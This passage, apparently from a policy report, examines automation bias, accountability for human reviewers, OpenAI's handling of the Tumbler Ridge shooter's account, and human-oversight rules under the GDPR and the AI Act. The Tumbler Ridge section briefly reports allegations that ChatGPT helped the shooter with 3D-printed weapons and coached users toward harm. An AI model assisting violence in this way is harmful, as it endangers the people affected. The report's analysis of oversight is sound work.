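In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability affects automation bias. As in their 1999 experiment, students in a simulated cockpit used a fallible automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the other students. Kupfer and colleagues report that these students also checked the aid's recommendations more.

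In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

Professional pilots gained less from being made accountable, and their performance did not change significantly when Mosier and colleagues tried it. A pilot already knows that a mistake can kill, so a researcher's instruction may add little, whereas a student in a simulator has much less reason to care. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also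 linked perceived accountability to less automation bias. These links could simply mean that careful people feel more accountable.

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether an employer could reduce automation bias with a paragraph of instructions. They asked 93 people, 90 percent of them full-time students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

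One group read basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems can make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. The third group read instead that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Added instruction | Participants | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right applicants out of five, first job | Right applicants out of five, second job |
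|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 33 | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Personal responsibility | 32 | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more on some measures. Compared with the group given basic instructions, they opened almost twice as many detailed pages for the first job and spent about twice as long reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot for the second. The instruction about responsibility made participants feel more responsible, but it didn't significantly change how much they checked. Neither instruction improved their choices, but people who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did.

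The experiment was too small to detect modest effects, and participants chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility for the outcome may not help as responsibility for the process does. They also point out that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so even the group with basic instructions may have felt responsible. Participants also had nothing to lose by giving a poor explanation. The instruction therefore resembled an on-screen notice that the final decision is the clerk's, and the result suggests that such a notice achieves little by itself.

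Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but were slower. If an insurer holds its clerks accountable for their decisions but still allows them forty seconds per claim, they won't have time to take the care it expects.

### Decisions that are easy to defend

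Accountability can make decisions worse as well as slower. Hall (2015) reviews studies that link it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. For example, a manager who has to defend a negative appraisal to the employee in person may write a kinder one.

A defensive decision is one that a person makes because it will be easy to justify, even though they think another would be better. Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim that the clerk thinks is probably honest. If the clerk pays a fraudster, the manager will ask why they ignored the software. If the clerk refuses an honest customer, they can say that they followed it. Suppose wrongly paying is therefore ten times as costly for the clerk as wrongly refusing. If p is the probability that the claim is honest, the clerk's two risks are equal when:

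10 × (1 − p) = p

This gives p = 10/11, so the clerk will pay only if they are at least 91 percent sure that the claim is honest. A clerk who is 80 percent sure will refuse it, knowing that the refusal is probably wrong. Doubling both punishments would not change this, because the break-even point depends only on their ratio.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors face a similar imbalance. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Within each case, the radiologist always made the same mistake, but the AI's role varied. In the brain bleed case, about 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and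 about 73 percent when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The cancer case showed a similar pattern. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case.

A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the AI marks, and so to send some healthy patients for further tests. But the jurors judged only missed illnesses, not cases where a radiologist followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary biopsy, so the study can't show that agreeing with the AI is always safer for the radiologist.

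*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 mock jurors read about a patient harmed after a doctor consulted an AI about treatment. The experiment varied the AI's advice and whether the doctor accepted it. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. In both studies, people read short descriptions alone, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ.

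Reviewers who can pass a case to somebody else may escalate it to protect themselves. The imaginary chatbot company had about 100,190 flagged users, of whom 190 were dangerous. Suppose a reviewer would suffer a thousand times as much for clearing a dangerous user as for reporting a harmless one to the police. The reviewer will report anyone with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being dangerous. The average flagged user has a chance of about 1 in 527, so the reviewer will report a flagged user unless something in the file lowers that chance enough.

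A killing may be a thousand times worse than a needless police visit, but the reviewer is comparing the consequences for their own career, and they don't bear the harm to the users they wrongly report. Banks that over-report customers face a similar imbalance, and so may judges who detain low-risk defendants after hearing about somebody else's crime. Weakening accountability would remove some of the pressure, but also the motive to look closely. A better remedy is to examine needless escalations as well as missed cases, and to hold the reviewer to account for both.

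### The Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility to people much more senior than a clerk. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, senior managers at banks have needed approval from a regulator and a written statement of what they are responsible for. The regime expanded to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

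If a firm breaks a rule, a regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of that part of the business. A bad result is not enough, because the regulator must show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. This is consistent with the research on process and outcome. At the imaginary insurer, the executive in charge of claims might have to explain why clerks had forty seconds per claim. But the customer couldn't use the regime to make that executive explain the decision about her kitchen.

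The regulators have applied the regime to a technology failure. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new IT system, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly. The case shows that regulators can punish an individual as well as the organisation, although Abarca's fine came five years after the failure.

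Evidence of the regime's wider effects is thin. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, most firms surveyed reported that it had improved behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. Other reforms, including new rules on bonuses, took effect in the same decade. The regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime, perhaps because managers now take more care or because it is hard to prove that a manager acted unreasonably. In July 2025 the government proposed changes that it hoped would halve the regime's administrative burden.

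## The Tumbler Ridge case: from an automated flag to a decision about the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user's account but decided not to report her to the police. Eight months later she killed two people at her family home and six at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI has confirmed the main steps of its decision but has not published the conversations behind it, so outsiders can examine the procedure more easily than the judgement.

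### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI described how it handled the case in a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI found that she had broken the rules and closed the account, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning" and didn't contact the police.

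The Wall Street Journal revealed the decision in February 2026, after the attack. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources for its account of what happened inside the company. According to those sources, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. The sources also said that roughly a dozen employees debated the case and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, but the number of employees and their opinions come from the unnamed sources.

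Some later accounts go further than the Journal did. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the mother of a wounded girl says that 12 employees advocated contacting the Canadian authorities. The Journal reported that about 12 employees took part in the debate and only some of them wanted to call the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

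### Credible and imminent

OpenAI would refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. This threshold could exclude someone who owns a rifle and talks seriously about attacking a school next year, because that risk is credible but perhaps not imminent.

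The attack came almost eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent in June, even though a call to the police might have saved lives. In that case, the fault lay in the standard reviewers had to apply, and more careful reviewers would have reached the same decision. But the conversations may instead have contained signs of immediate danger that OpenAI misjudged. Someone would have to read them to know which explanation is correct.

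A company has good reason to consider whether an attack is imminent. If the attack is months away, the company can wait for clearer evidence before sending the police to somebody's home, but waiting makes sense only if somebody keeps watching. By banning the account, OpenAI cut off its main source of further evidence, and it hadn't told anyone else that there was something to watch for.

OpenAI's explanation also differs slightly from its standard, because O'Leary's letter refers to planning and the standard is about risk. A person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot about a plan, and a reviewer who looks for a target, a weapon and a date will miss someone who mentions only one.

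### Who read the conversations and who decided

The employees who saw the messages as warning signs urged senior management to call the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report. If this is right, these employees could recommend a referral but couldn't make one. They had the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but not enough power over the result.

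A company can reasonably want senior approval before it sends the police to a user's home. One alarmed reviewer may be mistaken, and managers who see many cases can treat similar users alike. How well they decide depends largely on whether they read the conversations themselves, because a summary of several days of messages could easily leave out the remark that worried the reviewer most.

Some of OpenAI's employees reportedly spoke up, unlike the students who overheard a seizure and often stayed in their rooms. Their debate therefore doesn't fit the usual picture of diffused responsibility. A training course on personal responsibility would have done little for these employees, because they already felt responsible and had failed to persuade the people in charge.

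The disagreement apparently went beyond one user. According to the Indian newspaper Mint's summary of a later Journal report, also based on unnamed sources, OpenAI's staff discussed roughly ten cases at a meeting in the summer of 2025 to work out when to call the police. The investigations team wanted to report far more cases than the 15 to 30 that the company typically referred each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with the views of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

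Each team may have been thinking of the mistakes it knew best. Investigators read frightening conversations every day and would find it hard to forget one that ended in a killing, while lawyers are more likely to think of the family that complains after the police come to the door for no reason. Neither team would learn much about the many users whose conversations were alarming but who never hurt anyone.

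### The second account

Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with another account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for identifying banned users who come back, but that the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. A Mother Jones reporter reviewed material from her chat history for *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) and found that she had continued to discuss violence and weapons with the chatbot until February 2026.

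OpenAI's detection therefore worked in June but failed afterwards. If the company had connected the two accounts, its reviewers would have seen that someone banned over violence had come back and was still discussing it. The first decision about whether to refer the case to the police was difficult, but this new evidence would have been a good reason to reconsider it and might have made the second decision much easier.

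In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI promised to ban a banned user's other accounts where it can and to try to stop the user from opening new ones. To do this reliably, the company would probably have to collect more identifying information from all its users, including the great majority who will never do anything to justify a ban.

### What the police already knew

The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar long before OpenAI contacted them. According to Mint's *Canada school shooting*, officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had detained her more than once for assessment. They had also taken guns from the home and later returned them.

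This history makes the effect of a call in June 2025 hard to guess. Officers who knew about the guns might have taken a report of violent conversations very seriously. But the police had already visited, detained her and removed weapons without preventing the attack. The British Columbia government claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is possible, but nobody can show that a call would have stopped the attack.

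The history does support sharing information, however. OpenAI had the conversations and the police had the file, but neither had both. At the imaginary chatbot company from earlier, about one flagged user in 527 was dangerous. Suppose the police have a relevant record for half of the 190 dangerous users in the queue and for 2 percent of the 100,000 harmless ones. Of the roughly 2,095 people with both a flag and a record, 95 are dangerous, or about one in 22.

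That is a great improvement, but 21 out of 22 people with both would still be harmless. To make the comparison, the company would also have to give the police the names of about 100,000 people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Having reviewers select the most worrying cases first would be better, but the company would again have to decide where to set the threshold.

### How OpenAI changed its criteria

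O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

The April post still required a risk to be imminent and credible, so OpenAI seems to have loosened what counts as evidence of such a risk rather than the standard itself. Reviewers may now find a risk imminent even if the user hasn't mentioned a date, but OpenAI hasn't said how far in the future an "imminent" risk can be.

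OpenAI seems to have started changing its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun to refine them with outside experts "several months ago", but her letter does not mention any re-examination of accounts banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI applied the new criteria only to new flags, the June case would have stayed closed even if it now clearly qualified. A company that loosens its criteria should review its recent bans for violence. This should be manageable, because its staff have already picked these cases out of a much larger number of flags.

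OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is also weak evidence that the new criteria work, because the people who made it knew what the user had done. A fairer test would mix her June conversations with those of other banned users and give them to reviewers who didn't recognise the case. It would also show how many of the other users those reviewers would report.

O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments.

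OpenAI announced more changes on 30 October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, the company has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their child's account over violence. Such measures give OpenAI options besides banning a user and calling the police. A parent may know whether a teenager is writing a horror story or has started collecting knives, which a reviewer can't learn from the conversation. But a parent may also be in danger, or may be the reason the teenager is angry.

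### Two hundred referrals in a quarter

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal's sources reported for earlier years. The comparison is rough because the company and the sources may have counted different things, and one quarter may not be typical. Still, the gap is so large that OpenAI has almost certainly become much more willing to contact the police.

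An increase in referrals to the police doesn't show that reviewers are choosing the right people. As Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. It also didn't say how many people the police investigated and found harmless. The 200 referrals in that quarter would be one in ten escalated cases if reviewers escalated 2,000, but one in a thousand if they escalated 200,000, and those would be very different policies.

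If about 85 percent of OpenAI's 200 referrals were mistaken, the same share as the imaginary chatbot company's decisions, about 170 would have concerned people who weren't planning anything. The real share could be far lower, since OpenAI escalates only a small number of cases and has experts to assess the hardest ones. It could also be higher, and a reader can't narrow it down without knowing how the referrals turned out.

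Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, it is hard to know whether the visit prevented one or the person would never have attacked anyway. Researchers had the same difficulty with defendants whom judges kept in jail. But OpenAI could ask the police whether they had found a weapon, a written plan or nothing, and publish the totals.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency government requests for user data, but it has no count of referrals over violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. But according to Rijo, it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

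### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports in support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Rijo's account of the farmer's case is second-hand, from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC.

The farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

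The objection has some force, because an investigator who sees only the man's messages can't tell whether "Then I wait behind the door" was part of a plan or an answer to a chatbot that had asked what happens next in the story. The missing replies might also make the man look worse, for instance if ChatGPT had urged him to get help and he had ignored it. Either way, the police and the court need both sides of the conversation, which OpenAI has.

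The referral may have saved a child's life if the allegations are true, but if they are false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom because of it. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration of what a referral can do than as evidence that referrals work. It also provides little information about the 200 cases in OpenAI's figure, because 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter began.

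### The case against more referrals

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. Some of those things are violent, but most of the people who write them are angry, frightened, curious or writing fiction. If they learn that a conversation might be reported to the police, some will stop confiding in chatbots, including some whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to seek help. O'Leary's letter describes referrals as a compromise between users' privacy and public safety.

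A police visit can also do harm. According to Mint, OpenAI was concerned about the distress that an unannounced visit can cause a young person and their family. For someone in a mental-health crisis, an armed officer at the door may be dangerous as well as distressing.

Mint also describes a teenager in Texas who acted out school shootings with ChatGPT for hours. He uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and as far as employees know, he hasn't committed any violence. The pictures and the map would still have given most people good reason to ask the police to check on him, whatever he did later. Judging the decision only by its outcome so far would ignore that evidence and count the decision as right, and the one about Van Rootselaar as wrong. OpenAI did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a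 school shooting.

Hindsight makes the signs in the Tumbler Ridge case look clearer than they may have been. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 users in 2025 whose conversations resembled Van Rootselaar's, and she was the only one who went on to kill. To report her under a general rule, the company would also have had to report the other 999 to the police. If only ten users had written anything similar, it would be hard to justify not reporting all ten. The public information about her is consistent with both possibilities.

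The case shows that a working detector, human review and employees who raise the alarm don't guarantee that anyone outside the company will hear of a dangerous user. It can't show how often OpenAI's reviewers are wrong, because the public learned of this decision only after the user had killed people, and newspapers don't report the cases where reviewers correctly leave a harmless user alone.

Commentators disagree about whether the law should require referrals to the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues for transparency rather than mandatory reporting. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), wants regulation and mandatory reporting.

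A duty to report would take the decision away from managers who worry about the company's reputation. But if the law punished companies only for missed cases, they would protect themselves by reporting almost everyone, as American banks are said to do with suspicious transactions. The police would then have to find the few dangerous users among thousands of reports. Transparency avoids this problem, but a company could publish its criteria and totals and still leave a dangerous person unreported. Transparency still seems the better first step, because lawmakers can't sensibly choose a threshold for compulsory reports until they know how many people each threshold would affect.

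### Lawsuits and inquiries

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. They accuse the company of failing to warn the authorities and of supplying a defective chatbot that neither challenged the user nor steered her towards help. The second accusation would apply even if no employee had seen the conversations. OpenAI responded that it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. A few days before the lawsuits, Altman had apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then the province's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

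The families' lawyers chose to sue in California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. They also said that parents of a wrongfully killed child can usually recover nothing under British Columbia's compensation law. No court had tested the families' claims when they sued.

In September another 30 plaintiffs, including staff and pupils who had witnessed the shooting, announced lawsuits. They are seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). These could show who made the decision, what that person had read and how they answered the employees who disagreed. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

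The province itself and the local school district sued on 21 September. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, they accuse OpenAI and Altman personally of negligence and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and they want the company to pay for a new school. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to show the province the conversations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI the following month over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

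Several Canadian bodies are also examining the case. The RCMP's investigation was still open in late September. Canada's AI Safety Institute has been assessing OpenAI's safety procedures. In March the province's chief coroner announced a public inquest, which will recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the coroner set no date but said the inquest could look at events from years before the attack. The inquest could therefore examine the police's earlier visits and the returned guns as well as OpenAI's decision, whereas the lawsuits focus on the company.

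In February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies and the people who run them accountable. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told CityNews (*‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026) that such a change could cover recklessness, or knowledge that a program was capable of counselling a crime. That would apply to the people responsible for the chatbot, but not necessarily to a manager who read a user's messages and decided not to call the police.

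Sharma's party has since lost a provincial election. On 19 November, she called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the province's lawsuit and keep pressing for changes to the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

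## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Niki Sharma wants to change Canada's Criminal Code so that prosecutors can act after an AI company has contributed to a crime. European law also intervenes earlier, by regulating how organisations make decisions about people. Its best-known rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

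### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

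An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the decision. Suppose the imaginary insurer refuses 1,000 claims a week. A clerk who spends 40 seconds on each claim needs about 11 hours, and one who spends 15 minutes reading each file needs 250. If both count as human involvement, the insurer can avoid Article 22 by paying for 11 hours of work and has no legal reason to pay for the other 239.

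Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid such rules if they are read literally. European data protection authorities saw this problem early, and their joint guidance says that human oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidance doesn't bind judges, so the courts had to decide how much a human must do.

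### The credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses such as banks. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

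A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision, and the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it can. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the effect, they relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, which meant that the score played a "determining role".

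The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could have withheld its reasoning because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score, so OQ couldn't have got an explanation from either. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The ruling also confirms that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

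The CJEU looked at what happened to people with low scores, and did not examine how any bank employee had reviewed an application. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the result depends on how the banks treated these applicants. If a lender's staff regularly approved people with low scores, a court might reach a different conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling more broadly, arguing that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to change it, if the score was decisive in practice.

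That reading would stop organisations from avoiding the rule by having a clerk spend forty seconds on each case, but the rule could also apply when a careful clerk has good reason to agree with a very accurate score.

### The risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the reviewers themselves in April 2023, when it decided three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

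Uber answered that the software only raised the first signal. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, describes a program that applied dozens of rules, after which two members of a risk team reviewed the case. Internal protocols required the team to examine other facts as well. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case in the lower court, adds that the two employees had to agree. On paper, this review was much stronger than the insurer's, which relied on a single clerk.

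The appeal court nevertheless found that Uber had breached Article 22 for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than purely symbolic. It gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. Uber also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear, according to an account in the AI Incident Database that apparently comes from the drivers' side.

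Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and the court accepted this as plausible evidence of human intervention. An interview shows that somebody listened, but not that they could change the result. The Kraków team may also have read the other three files carefully, but Uber lost those cases because it couldn't show that they had.

The three rulings also dealt with explanations. Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an earning profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court required the companies to disclose which factors they had considered and roughly how much each had counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

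But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš disagrees, and cites an Austrian authority that granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch reading gives organisations another reason to add a human, because if a clerk genuinely reviews a customer's claim, the customer may lose her right to know how the software scored it. The EU's later AI Act narrows this gap by giving people a separate right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk AI systems, even if a human took part.

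The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. The drivers' union, in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, says a district court later found that Uber had failed to comply with the order for two drivers, with a further €4,000 due for each day of delay. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a vendor's blog post, reports a far larger penalty from the Dutch data protection authority, but this needs confirmation from the authority. A foundation is also suing Uber, claiming that it allocates rides and sets pay automatically and unlawfully (Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). No court has yet accepted this claim.

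### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a person takes the final decision. These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. A fraud score for household insurance claims probably isn't, so the customer with the damaged kitchen would still depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

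Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the system and its risks, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

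Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Together the two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, though neither specifies how much time a reviewer needs for each case.

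Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, since a second person who has seen the first one's answer may repeat it. The rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

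The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it shouldn't fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, targets and training. A better screen won't help much if an insurer gives its clerks forty seconds for each case.

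Laux and Ruschemeier argue that displaying a warning would not be enough to meet the provider's duty, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning made people check more on some measures but didn't improve their choices. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. They also warn that a provider could overcorrect by designing a system that encourages needless overrides. The provider would look compliant, but the overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected.

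Providers may exempt a system on the high-risk list from these duties if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a human has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. Listed systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted, because they always count as high-risk.

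None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

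One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, called "harmonised standards", were late. They are meant to turn words like "effective" into specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. They had not appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. McClune (2026) still complained in a November opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly how to comply with the Act or enforce it. That is slightly unfair, since Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, but an insurer couldn't learn from it whether ten minutes per case is enough.

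Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Even if an organisation trains its reviewers, warns them about automation bias and gives them an override button, a court could find that the score determined the outcome.

### The British test and the American statutes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

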